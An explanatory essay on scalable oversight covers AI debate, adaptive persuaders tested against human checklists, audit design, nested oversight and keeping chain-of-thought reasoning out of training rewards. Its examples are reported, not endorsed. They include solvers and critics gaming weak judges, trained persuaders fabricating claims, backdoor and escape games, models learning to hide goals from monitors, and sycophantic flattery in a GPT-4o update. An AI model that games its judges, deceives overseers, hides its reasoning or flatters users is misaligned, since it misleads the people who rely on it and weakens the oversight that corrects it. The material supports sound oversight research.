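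Their human judges saw only highly optimized debaters, so those results provide no such comparison. The nearest human evidence comes from Michael and colleagues. When skilled people argued instead of GPT-4, judges' accuracy rose from 78% to 84% in debates and fell from 80% to 74% in consultancies. Both changes were in the direction the theory predicts, but neither was statistically significant.

Harder training may also shrink the advantage of truth. Khan and colleagues report that their models often conceded when defending a wrong answer, and attribute this to earlier training that encouraged honesty. Such a model starts with a low $L$. Training it to win would stop it from conceding and could raise $L$ quickly.

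Early experiments with AI judges gave mixed results. In a 2024 study, Kenton and others at Google DeepMind had weaker models judge stronger ones on a wide range of tasks. Judges who heard a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered directly, except when the debaters had information that the judge lacked. However, the debaters had not been trained to debate.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one Gemini model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticize solutions, while a weaker Gemini model judged whether each solution was correct. Without a critic, the solver learned to win the judge's approval with wrong answers, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge could tell right solutions from wrong ones for much longer. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and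 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% when the reward came from an answer key.

In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic's critiques grew longer until it won on almost every problem, because the judge favored long arguments. Penalizing critiques longer than a limit of 50 to 150 words solved this, but it also left the critic less room to explain real errors. Kenton and colleagues think that training will probably lead debaters to exploit the judge unless developers add such limits.

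An opponent in a debate is also a persuader, and can talk a judge out of right answers as well as wrong ones. People may be vulnerable to this too, since the AI that Hackenburg and colleagues tested lost much of its persuasive advantage when they limited its responses to human length and speed. No published experiment appears to have tested debaters trained this way on human judges, so nobody knows which weaknesses they would find in people.

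### Errors that neither side can find

In the full version of the 2018 proposal, the judge only has to follow one part of the argument. The debaters break a claim into smaller claims, pick one they disagree about, break that up too, and repeat until they reach one the judge can settle. Suppose an answer rests on ten claims, each of those on ten more, and each of those on another ten, with one false claim among the thousand at the bottom. A reviewer who checks one of the thousand at random has a 0.1% chance of finding the error, but she finds it every time if an opponent who knows where it is leads her to it.

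In 2020, Barnes and Christiano described how a dishonest debater can remove this advantage by making an *obfuscated argument*, which contains an error that neither the judge nor the honest debater can locate. The honest debater may be certain that the conclusion is false and still not know which of the thousand claims to attack. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the honest debater can then do no better than guess at random, which returns the reviewer's chance of finding the error to 0.1%.

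Changing the rules of judging doesn't solve the problem, because it only moves the reviewer's threshold for accepting an argument. If she accepts every argument in which the opponent can't point to a flaw, she will accept obfuscated lies. If she rejects long arguments whenever the opponent insists there is a flaw somewhere, she will also reject sound ones.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) changes the opponent's task. One debater, the prover, breaks the claim into smaller claims, and the opponent, the estimator, only assigns a probability to each. The prover then picks a smaller claim whose estimate it says is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

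A simplified example shows why this helps. Suppose a false conclusion depends on 200 steps, and each step looks 99.5% likely to be true. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them hold is

$$0.995^{200} \approx 37\%$$

The estimator can therefore cast doubt on the conclusion without finding the error. To defend the conclusion, the prover has to show that a particular estimate is wrong, which it can't reliably do if it doesn't know where the error is either.

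The same arithmetic would count against a true conclusion with 200 sound steps if an honest estimator were unsure about each one. The protocol therefore needs an assumption called *stability*, roughly that small mistakes in the estimates don't change the conclusion much. According to the paper, an honest estimator can still defeat any wrong argument without stability, but the protocol may fail to establish some right answers.

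The result is a proof that, between idealized debaters, the honest side can win with computing power comparable to its opponent's. It does not show that training would find the winning strategy. It also assumes that the judge correctly settles the small claims the debate ends on, and people make systematic mistakes on small claims too.

### When the opponent is no help

Debate also depends on evidence that the judge can trust. When Khan and colleagues removed the verified quotations in a test with AI judges, accuracy fell in both debate and consultancy. They point out that without these quotations, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer is correct, and the judge would have no way to tell. Carro and colleagues gave their debaters no text against which software could verify quotations, which may be one reason their human judges were still wrong 42% of the time. An opponent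 may help a reviewer mainly by pointing her to the relevant evidence, which is of little use if she can't check it.

Two copies of one model can also miss the same things. If both misread clause 31, neither will point out the error. The experiments largely hide this problem because researchers assign one debater to the right answer and, in the story experiments, give that debater the text that proves it. Outside an experiment, nobody knows which answer is right.

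The figures from Michael and colleagues give an idea of the cost. Judges accepted 16% of wrong answers in debates and 40% when a dishonest consultant faced no opponent. Suppose a quarter of the insurance system's wrong answers fall in the shared blind spot, where the opponent is as good as absent. If each round of training again makes wrong answers more common in proportion to how often reviewers accept them, the miss rate climbs:

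| Rounds of training | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in the blind spot | 25% | 45% | 68% | 84% |
| Miss rate | 22% | 27% | 32% | 36% |

It approaches 40%, the rate with no opponent at all. The calculation assumes that the opponent never learns to catch the errors it misses at first. Using a model from a different developer as the opponent might reduce these misses, though models trained on similar data probably share some mistakes. None of the human experiments tested this.

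The debaters may also differ in skill. An accuracy of 88% corresponds to an advantage of about 346 Elo points for arguing the truth. If the dishonest debater is 200 points more skilled, the judge's accuracy drops to about 70%. It drops to 50% if the gap is 346 points, and to 19% if it is 600.

Using copies of one model prevents most of this, but one role may still be easier than the other, as the long-winded critic showed. The judge's skill also matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games. For the same gap in skill between overseer and AI, debate worked best, but every method did worse as the gap widened.

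## How to test a defense against a persuader that adapts

Few of the experiments with people tested a defense against a persuader that had learned from judges using a defense. The AI teammate in the trivia game of Musaffar and colleagues came closest, but it could only choose when to be wrong. No published experiment appears to have measured how much of the benefit of a warning or checklist remains after a persuader has trained on the people who use it. Such a test is feasible, and computer security researchers worked out many of the rules for it years ago.

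### The persuader moves last

The insurance company writes the reviewer's checklist first and trains its system on her decisions afterward. A test should keep that order. Researchers finish the defense, down to the wording of the lesson, and freeze it. Only then do they let a persuader search for its best reply. If $M(d, p)$ is the miss rate of judges who use defense $d$ against persuader $p$, the defense is worth

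$$\max_{p \in P} M(d, p)$$

where $P$ is the set of persuaders that the researchers consider realistic, for example every system that can learn from 50,000 decisions but can't alter the policy. The best defense has the lowest maximum.

An average across persuaders would depend on which ones the researchers included. If reviewers with the checklist accept 35% of a prompted persuader's wrong answers and 62% of those from a persuader trained against the checklist, the average is about 49%. Adding three more prompted persuaders just like the first lowers it to 40%, though the checklist hasn't changed. The worst case, here 62%, is the wrong measure only where nothing adapts, as when reviewers work through an archive of old answers.

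Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) set out this rule for image classifiers in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They define an adaptive attack as one built after the defense is completely specified, using knowledge of it, so anyone who changes a defense after the test has to test it again. They examined nine defenses from a single conference, all of which were claimed to hold up against attackers with full knowledge, and got past six completely and a seventh partially. They also point out that one successful attack refutes a defense, but the defense's inventor has to show that no attack can succeed.

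Testing adaptively did not solve the problem. By 2020 the inventors of nearly all new defenses were testing them against adaptive attacks, up from a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen of the adaptively tested defenses they picked. The inventors had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defense without adapting it to their own. Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, report the same pattern for twelve defenses of language models. The lesson for the insurance company is that whoever wrote the checklist shouldn't also build the persuader that tests it, because a separate team paid for each wrong answer that gets through would try harder.

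Athalye and colleagues also recommend using the most damaging attack for each image rather than the attack that does best overall. Suppose one style of argument gets people to accept the wrong answer on 40% of questions and another style does so, independently, on 45%. A persuader that can pick the better style for each question succeeds on $1 - 0.60 \times 0.55 = 67\%$.

Human judges are harder to test than classifiers because a judge might accept an answer today and reject it tomorrow. Suppose ten versions of a persuader would each get judges to accept wrong answers 50% of the time in the long run. If researchers test each version on 100 wrong answers, the best of the ten will typically score about 58% by luck. Researchers should therefore choose the strongest version with one group of judges and measure its success rate with another.

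### The missing experiment

The test uses questions about policies, each with a right and a wrong answer that an expert has confirmed. Researchers give the checklist to a random half of the judges, then randomly assign each judge to one of the four kinds of persuader, which makes eight groups. The approval-trained persuader learns from judges without the checklist, and the defense-trained one from judges who have it. Each persuader argues for the right answer to half of its questions and the wrong answer to the other half, so it can't raise its score by becoming more accurate. The questions where it argues for the right answer also show whether the checklist only makes people suspicious.

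The table shows possible results of such an experiment. Judges without the checklist accept 80% of right answers throughout, and judges with it accept 75%.

| Persuader | Miss rate without checklist | Miss rate with checklist | Points prevented | Added $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 60% | 35% | 25 | 0.47 |
| Informed | 58% | 46% | 12 | 0.14 |
| Approval-trained | 74% | 55% | 19 | 0.35 |
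| Defense-trained | 70% | 62% | 8 | 0.05 |

The share of the benefit that survives is the reduction against the defense-trained persuader divided by the reduction against the prompted one:

$$\frac{70 - 62}{60 - 35} = \frac{8}{25} = 32\%$$

Most human tests of defenses cover only the first row. One example is Fan and colleagues' test of a role-play tutorial, which cut people's odds of being persuaded by 42%.

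Only 11% of the added discernment remains (0.05 of 0.47, last column), a worse result than the miss rates show. Most of the eight points come from judges rejecting more of everything, including five more right answers in every hundred.

The grid also allows a second comparison. Without the checklist, the company's reviewers would face a system trained on reviewers who lack one, and would miss 74% of its wrong answers. With the checklist, they would miss at most 62%. The company can use this 12-point difference to decide whether to adopt the checklist, whereas the eight-point difference measures how much the checklist helps against one particular system. A percentage alone can mislead in either comparison. For example, a defense that prevents three misses per hundred at first and two later has a surviving share of 67%, but the three and the two may both be noise.

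The experiment needs an agreed measure of success before training begins. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) lists many things that researchers count as successful persuasion, including a language model's verdict, the listener's own report of belief, and whether a payment went through. Here the reward and the final score should both be a person's decision to accept or reject. A ninth group, given the policy and the question but no AI answer, would show whether people do worse with the persuader than on their own. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which covers nine studies with 10,101 people, used a similar control group that read information cards instead of talking to a model.

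### How many judgments it takes

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference while keeping the risk of a false alarm at 5%. For two miss rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of judged wrong answers that each group needs is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

To tell 40% from 50%, that is $7.85 \times 0.49 / 0.01$, or about 385.

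| Miss rates to tell apart | Judged wrong answers per group |
|---|---|
| 35% and 60% | 59 |
| 40% and 50% | 385 |
| 62% and 70% | 547 |

Showing that any of the checklist's benefit survives the persuader's training takes a sample about nine times as large as the one needed to show that the checklist works against a prompted persuader. Even with 547 wrong answers in each of the four groups used to estimate the 32%, the 95% interval would run from about 10% to 55%. That would rule out a complete loss of the benefit but couldn't distinguish a defense that keeps a sixth of its benefit from one that keeps half.

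These figures assume that every judgment is independent. In practice some judges are more gullible than others, so ten verdicts from one judge carry less information than ten verdicts from ten judges. If each judge sees $m$ wrong answers and the correlation between verdicts from the same judge is $\rho$, researchers have to multiply $n$ by $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With ten answers each and a correlation of 0.1, the 385 judgments become about 730, from 73 judges. Reusing the same few wrong answers creates a similar problem, because one of them may be unusually convincing.

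For complicated designs, researchers can simulate the experiment many times and count how often it detects the effect. Feroz and Kunst (2026) did this in *Can AI Debias the News?* for a study in which each person rated ten headlines, and found that they needed 170 people for a 90% chance of detecting a small effect.

Eight groups with 730 wrong answers and 730 right ones each require about 11,700 verdicts. At the $2 per verdict that Russell and colleagues paid their experts, that is an affordable $23,000 or so. Training the persuader costs much more. The reward model that Hackenburg and colleagues used to select replies was trained on 56,283 conversations, and a persuader that adapts over several rounds needs new verdicts in each round.

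### Simulated judges

Training the persuader against a language model that plays the judge, as Wei and colleagues did with their AI juror, is cheaper than training it against people. This training is useless if the persuader only learns what works on language models.

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful attempt so far to build a realistic listener. People discussed a claim with GPT-5 and reported their belief after every message. The researchers then grouped people by how their beliefs changed. About half barely moved, while the rest moved a lot early on and then drifted partway back.

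Their simulated listener has a small network of related beliefs, each with a probability. For the claim that social media are making people stupid, one such belief might be that short videos reduce attention spans. A language model splits each of the persuader's messages into points. Each point shifts the beliefs it bears on, by an amount that depends on its relevance and on whether this listener responds more to logic, emotion or authority. The language model then writes a reply that fits the updated beliefs.

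A language model that rated how human conversations seemed gave this listener 81 out of 100, real people 80, and an ordinary language model playing the listener 65. These scores only measure how human a conversation looks to a language model. In a more direct test, Moore and colleagues started each simulation from real people's initial beliefs and compared the final beliefs with those people's. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.143 for the network, 0.145 for the ordinary model, and 0.151 for predictions based on other people with similar starting beliefs. The test covered a single claim, and Moore and colleagues call it a pilot.

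The stronger argument for their listener, a belief network, is that it resists bare assertion. They included a persuader that only repeats that a claim is true or false. It shifted the beliefs of ordinary language-model listeners more than GPT-5 did. One simulated listener's belief that governments should have the right to censor the internet rose from 3% to 92% after the bare assertions and stayed at 3% after GPT-5's arguments. Among six persuaders, the repeater ranked second against one kind of language-model listener, first against another, and last against the belief network. A persuader trained on the ordinary listeners could therefore earn most of its reward without learning to argue.

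Other simulated participants also respond where people don't. Feroz and Kunst had a language model replace the emotive words in headlines from MSNBC, a liberal news outlet, and showed the results to 179 Republicans. The rewording had no effect on them but had robust effects on simulated Republicans from all six models tested. Feroz and Kunst cite Cui, Li and Zhou, who repeated 156 psychology experiments with language models and reproduced most of the main effects, though generally at an inflated size. According to *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026), half of the simulated results showed no effect, or the opposite one, where the human study had found an effect. When the direction was right, the simulated effect was more often too large than too small.

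If the simulated judge used in training is too gullible, the persuader stops improving too early. Once the judge accepts 95% of wrong answers, the persuader has almost no reward left to gain. It may then fail against real people, and the researchers may mistakenly credit the defense.

Simulations can also underestimate how often persuaders succeed with people. In the experiments of Wachowiak and colleagues, manipulative chatbots succeeded with 65.4% of people but only 34.7% of simulated listeners, though the figures aren't strictly comparable because the simulations used 14 scenarios and the human study used four. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) reports that persuaders succeeded with people far more often than they would have with a simulated rational listener. Researchers therefore can't correct simulated results by subtracting a fixed amount.

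Simulated judges also seem to be poor at ranking arguments as people do. This matters more than a wrong average, because a persuader learns from which arguments do better. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, paired each of 391 British people with a simulated version of that person. The simulations shifted position more often than the people did, but by less, and they could not predict which comments people would find convincing.

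*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used posts from a Reddit forum where people say which replies changed their view. Eight models agreed only slightly with the forum's users (kappa of 0.079 to 0.178) and considerably more with one another. A persuader trained against a panel of different models could therefore still learn what persuades the models but not people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) likewise concludes that agreement among simulators cannot replace a check with people.

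In *Ψ-Bench* (2026), the same persuader got similar scores with people and with simulations built from their profiles, which is some evidence that simulations can stand in for people. But a language model gave those scores, so they show that the conversations looked alike. They don't show that the same arguments worked on both.

Simulated judges are still useful for training, as long as people do the final judging. If a persuader trained on simulations fools real reviewers who have the checklist, the checklist has failed, however the persuader was trained. If it doesn't fool them, the researchers should look at how it does against reviewers without the checklist. If those reviewers accept 60% of its wrong answers, the same as for a prompted persuader, the training didn't carry over to people and the researchers learn nothing about the checklist. If they accept 74%, the training did carry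 over, and the result is some evidence that the checklist works.

The simulated judge also has to respond to the defense as people do. If it heeded nine alerts in ten while real reviewers heeded only half, a persuader trained on it would learn to avoid alerts that many people ignore anyway. After each round of training, researchers could correct the simulated judge using a few hundred human verdicts on the newest answers.

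### How long each side may adapt

Athalye and colleagues consider it meaningless to limit an attacker's computing power artificially. If an attack takes ten seconds on one defense and one second on another, the first defense is no more robust. Human verdicts are scarcer than computing time, so a test persuader should get as many as a real one would. If a company has ten reviewers who spend three minutes on each answer, seven hours a day, they make 1,400 decisions a day. A test persuader that has learned from 5,000 verdicts has had less than four days' worth of that feedback.

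The only reliable way to find how much of a defense's benefit lasts is to keep training the persuader until several rounds bring no further gain. Extrapolating from early rounds is too sensitive to measurement error. Suppose the checklist prevents 25 misses per hundred before training, 15 after one round and 10 after two. If the losses keep shrinking by the same ratio, the benefit levels off at 5. But if the last reading had been 9, the same method would predict that the benefit falls to zero, and if it had been 11, that it levels off at about 8. Readings from 547 wrong answers per group are uncertain by more than five points either way.

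Real reviewers also learn, which a test with a frozen checklist ignores. Researchers can account for this by freezing the rule for updating the defense instead of its content. Suppose the company writes a new lesson every four weeks from recent wrong answers, and each lesson brings the miss rate back down to 35%. Between lessons, the persuader adapts, and the miss rate closes half of its remaining gap to 62% each week. The miss rate then averages about 53%. With a new lesson every week, it averages about 43%. The company would be comparing how fast the defense updates with how fast the persuader adapts. The persuader still adapts last because it trains against the updating rule as well as the current lesson.

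Whether the persuader should face the same judges in training and in the final test depends on where the defense will be used. The company's system will face the same ten reviewers for months and can learn their individual habits, so testing it on strangers would make the checklist look more effective than it is. A warning meant for the general public is better tested on new judges.

### Training a system to deceive participants

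The experiment rewards a system for getting people to believe false things, so an ethics committee has to approve it. Earlier persuasion studies offer some precedent. Wachowiak and colleagues explained the design to participants afterward and let them withdraw their data. Moore and colleagues had approval from their university's review board, warned participants about contentious content and let them stop at any time.

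A persuader that learns is harder for a committee to approve than the ones in those studies. The committee can read a prompted persuader's instructions before anyone talks to it, but it can't know in advance what a trained persuader will write in its tenth round. The committee could instead approve limits, such as a fixed set of topics, a filter for threats and personal attacks, and a person who reads a sample of answers before each new round. Each limit also narrows the range of persuaders tested, so the measured worst case may be milder than the real one.

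Debriefing may not undo the effect. In one of Hackenburg and colleagues' studies, more than a third of the opinion shift remained a month later. Using invented insurance policies avoids most of this harm, because a false belief about a policy that doesn't exist harms nobody. They would be a poor choice for testing a defense against political persuasion, which requires opinions that people actually hold.

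The test also leaves the researchers with a system that has learned how to deceive people who are on their guard. Moore and colleagues raise the same concern about their simulated listener, because an accurate model of how people change their minds is useful to anyone who wants to manipulate them. Training the system only on insurance questions would give little protection, because the prosecutors trained by Wei and colleagues went on to fabricate claims when selling houses too. The researchers could publish the miss rates and keep the model private or delete it, but then nobody else could check the result with the same persuader. Having a reward model choose among an unmodified system's replies would avoid creating a trained deceiver, but the test would be weaker and the reward model would need protecting too.

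## What happens when defended judges train the AI

If an insurance company gives its reviewers a checklist and then trains its system on their decisions, it is training the system against the checklist. The same thing happens in any scalable oversight method whose judges also supply the training ratings, even if no one intends it.

### What careful raters remove and what they leave

Suppose that at the start, 50% of the system's answers are right, 42% are wrong in ways the checklist exposes, and 8% are wrong in ways it doesn't. Reviewers who use the checklist accept 80% of the right answers, 20% of the exposed wrong ones, and 80% of the hidden wrong ones. Reviewers without it accept 60% of the wrong answers it would have exposed and accept the other two kinds at the same rates as reviewers who use it. Each round of training again reweights the answers by how often reviewers accept them.

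| Share of answers | Before training | After three rounds with undefended reviewers | After three rounds with checklist users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 50% | 66% | 85% |
| Wrong, and the checklist exposes them | 42% | 23% | 1% |
| Wrong, and the checklist misses them | 8% | 11% | 14% |

Training on careful raters produces a better system, but the checklist loses most of its value as a check because nearly all the wrong answers that remain are ones it misses. Before training, a reviewer with the checklist accepted 30% of wrong answers. She now accepts 75%, but would accept 39% if the company had trained the system on undefended reviewers. The company is still slightly better off overall because wrong answers are rarer. About 11% of all the answers she sees are wrong ones that she accepts, compared with 13% under the alternative.

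This trade looks good only because the system could produce right answers for training to favor. On questions that it always gets wrong, where people most need oversight, the same three rounds of training with checklist users raise the share of wrong answers the checklist misses from 16% to 92%.

### Reserving some judges for audits

The company could keep the verdicts of two of its ten reviewers out of the reward and use them only in a report. Those two would judge about 280 of the 1,400 answers a day, so this would directly reduce the training data by a fifth.

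Keeping the auditors separate from the raters achieves little if both use the same checklist, because the system has already found what the checklist misses by training on the other eight reviewers. The auditors need a defense that the raters don't use, such as searching the whole policy for exceptions. The company therefore has to leave one of its better defenses out of training, where it would have made the system more accurate.

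The audit also becomes less reliable if the company keeps acting on its results. Statisticians face the same problem with a *holdout set*, data set aside to test conclusions drawn from other data. The first test is reliable, but if the analyst changes the analysis in response to the result and tests again on the same data, later versions begin to fit chance features of that sample. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) warn in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that repeated adaptive reuse can easily lead to this overfitting.

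An extreme case shows how little information it takes. Suppose the audit consists of 400 questions on whether a policy covers something, with answers confirmed by experts. The company tries 200 versions of a system that knows nothing about insurance and guesses at random. It sees only each version's total score. About 100 versions score above 50% by luck, with an average near 52%. The company keeps those and builds a final system that gives each question the answer most of them gave. With $\Phi$ again as the reverse of $z$, its expected score on the audit is about

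$$\Phi\left(2 \times 0.02 \times \sqrt{100}\right) = \Phi(0.4) \approx 66\%$$

On any other questions, it would still score 50%. Nobody would build a system this way on purpose, but a company does something similar when it keeps every change that raised the audit score and drops every change that lowered it.

One remedy is to reveal less. Suppose the company learns only whether each version passed. Ten audits can then produce at most $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ different sequences of results, and so lead the company to at most 1,024 different final versions. If the sample is large enough to be accurate for all of them at once, it is accurate for whichever one the company ends up with. A standard bound gives the sample size that keeps the error within five points, with 95% confidence, after $b$ bits of feedback:

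$$n = \frac{\ln 40 + b \ln 2}{2 \times 0.05^2}$$

The bound requires 738 verified answers with no feedback, about 2,100 after ten pass-or-fail results, and more than 20,000 if the company sees the exact score each time. The bound covers the worst case, so the real need is usually smaller. Dwork and colleagues give guarantees based on this idea of counting how much an analyst has learned, and a practical method for reusing a holdout set. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), that method can handle only a limited number of bad hypotheses, and that limit grows with the square of the holdout's size. The 2018 paper's own method returns only yes or no.

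Drawing new questions for every audit avoids the problem with the sample but doesn't correct the auditors' blind spots. If they always overlook exceptions in the policy's appendix, a version with errors there will pass on new questions too. Each time the company rejects versions that fail and promotes one that passes, it favors errors the auditors can't see. This selection is much weaker than a reward on every answer, since the company might make ten such choices a year, but it will eventually make the audit uninformative unless the auditors' methods improve too.

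### Rewarding verified answers

Where an answer key exists, the company can reward correct answers regardless of the reviewer's opinion. In the control run by Wen and colleagues, a reward for correctness raised the miss rate far less than rewards that imitated people. But if a policy specialist needs an hour to settle a question, verifying a tenth of the company's 1,400 daily answers takes 140 hours a day, so the company would need 20 specialists working seven hours each to check the work of ten reviewers.

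Even so, verifying a small share can have a large effect. Suppose reviewers accept 80% of right answers and 70% of a well-adapted system's wrong ones. A specialist's verdict replaces the reviewer's on a random share $v$ of answers. The ratio of the average reward for a right answer to that for a wrong one is then

$$\frac{0.80\,(1-v) + v}{0.70\,(1-v)}$$

Verifying a tenth of answers raises the ratio from 1.14 to 1.30, which roughly doubles the advantage of being right. Verification works only if the system can't tell which answers a specialist will see. If specialists verify every question about storm damage and none about liability, training can make the system honest about storms but only convincing about liability.

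Verification that is too easy to pass can lead to a different error. The programming models in that earlier experiment learned to pass two easy tests and little else. If a company marks an answer as verified once software finds the cited clause in the policy, it rewards citing real clauses, which a wrong answer can also do. The company also can't use the same verified answers for both training and the audit, so it needs a second verified sample that is kept out of training.

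### Varying the checks

Choosing checks at random could keep the system from adapting to any one of them. Suppose check A compares the figures in an answer with the policy, and check B looks for exceptions the answer leaves out. Check A catches 80% of answers with wrong figures but only 20% of those that omit an exception, and check B does the reverse. If reviewers always use A, training moves the system toward omissions, of which reviewers catch only 20%. If they toss a coin between A and B for each answer, they catch 50% of both kinds of error, and the system gains nothing by switching from one kind to the other.

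The coin toss has drawbacks even before the system adapts. If the system only gets figures wrong, the coin toss catches 50% of the wrong answers, while check A alone would catch 80%. Reviewers also have to master both checks, and the ratings become noisier because the same answer may pass one day and fail the next. The benefit disappears if both checks usually miss a third kind of error. If A and B each catch only 20% of answers that misread an ambiguous word, training will move the system toward misreadings, whichever check the coin selects. Choosing at random which claims to check has the same limit.

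### An opponent, and a growing gap in ability

Training an opponent alongside the system, as in debate, lets the defense improve too, but it roughly doubles the computation required. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) also warn in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge.

Engels and colleagues mainly asked how oversight fares as the AI becomes more capable than its overseer. They had AI models of different strengths play four games against each other, usually with a weaker "Guard" trying to stop a stronger "Houdini." In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden killer among them. In Debate, the Guard judges a debate between Houdinis. In Backdoor Code, the Guard inspects a program for a hidden malfunction, and in Wargames it tries to keep an AI from escaping in a simulated story. They gave each model separate Elo ratings as Guard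 and as Houdini, and compared these with its Chatbot Arena rating, a stand-in for general ability.

The effect of a model's general capability differed between games. In Debate, on a set of trick questions called TruthfulQA, more capable models made better judges, but more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In Backdoor Code, general capability helped a model much more when it was hiding the malfunction than when it was looking for one. But stronger models were better only at producing backdoors that worked, and their working backdoors were no more likely to get past the Guard.

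Engels and colleagues then estimated the success rate of *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so three steps that each have a 90% chance of success have a 73% chance of all succeeding. The table gives their estimates for a total gap of 400 Elo points in general ability, using the number of steps that works best for each game.

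| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate's lead is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who picks at random is right 50% of the time, while a random player in the other games almost never wins. The estimates also assume that the linear trends fitted to the tested models won't level off.

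All the players were AI systems, so the numbers can't be read as success rates for human overseers. The Houdinis were also prompted to persuade rather than trained to. Engels and colleagues would have preferred to train models to be adversarial, but couldn't because many were proprietary. The lack of training may explain why the stronger models did not hide their backdoors better, since nothing had rewarded them for it. Training on the Guards' verdicts would reward them for hiding backdoors.

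The findings do matter for a company that relies on human reviewers. Each new version of its system may be more capable, while the reviewers' abilities stay about the same, so the gap would widen. The company could give the reviewers an AI assistant that also improves, but then someone has to make sure the assistant is trustworthy, which is the problem nested oversight tries to solve.

### Keeping evidence out of the reward

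A developer can also read a source of evidence without letting it affect the reward. Many models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. A model that is about to cheat sometimes says so in its reasoning, where a monitor can flag it. If the reward depended on that reasoning, training would favor reasoning that looks innocent, whether or not the model then cheated.

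OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. One of its guidelines, as The Indian Express reports in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. (The graders are programs that score the model's output during training.)

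Developers have found it hard to keep graders from reading a model's reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines OpenAI's discovery that graders for some of its recent models had accidentally read the models' reasoning. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the model's attempts at tasks. Anthropic made a larger mistake of the same kind. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time.

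OpenAI checked whether the accident had done damage and found no easily measured effect on the graders' scores. Its measure of how well monitors can detect misbehavior also stayed fairly constant. Redwood's reviewer mostly agrees that substantial harm is unlikely, but describes a case that both tests would miss. A model might mention a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the attempts that the faulty grader scores, and the grader might mark down only those. That would be about 15 of every million attempts overall, but training runs are so large that the model might still learn to stop mentioning the goal. The reviewer estimates a chance of around 3% that the accident suppressed this sort of evidence.

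Shielding the reasoning from the graders may not be enough either. Researchers have observed that rewarding only the final output can change the reasoning too, and a model trained on the output of an earlier model may inherit its habits. Developers can also undo the separation if they read the reasoning, see a trick, and adjust the reward until the trick no longer appears there. This trains against the reasoning even though no grader saw it. To keep the reasoning out of the reward, developers therefore have to give up the most direct way of punishing what they find in it.

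OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes evaluating monitorability (how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behavior from a model's reasoning and actions) during training and before deployment. Developers can then notice if this evidence deteriorates, as long as the measure is not part of the reward.

### When approval rises and correctness doesn't

A company can watch for the problem without knowing which trick its system has learned. Each month, it can draw 400 of the system's answers at random and have specialists work out the correct answers, with no time limit and without first seeing what the system said. It can then track the share of answers that reviewers approve and the share that are correct. If approval rises from 62% to 74% while verified correctness rises only from 60% to 61%, either the reviewers have become more lenient or the system has become better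 at winning their approval.

The company knows its approval rate almost exactly, because it has tens of thousands of decisions a month. Correctness is less certain. The margin of error for a sample of 400 is at most

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{400}} \approx 4.9 \text{ points}$$

With two separate samples of 400 questions, the measured change has a margin of error of about 7 points. The problem would probably have been detectable in two of the three training runs by Wen and colleagues, where approval rose by 9.4 and 14.3 points. The third run, with a rise of 6.0 points, would have remained in doubt. Testing both versions of the system on the same 400 questions is more precise. If training changes whether the answer is right on 20% of the questions, the margin falls to about 4.4 points.

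The gap may mean that the system has become misleading, but approval can also rise because right answers have become easier to follow. To find out, the company has to measure the miss rate, the share of wrong answers in the sample that reviewers accepted. This rate gets harder to estimate as the system improves. If 90% of its answers are right, a sample of 400 contains only about 40 wrong ones, and the miss rate is uncertain by about 15 points in either direction. Reducing that uncertainty to 5 points would take around 4,000 verified answers.

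In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more flattering. The model validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had approval figures for the update but no comparable measure of this problem. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

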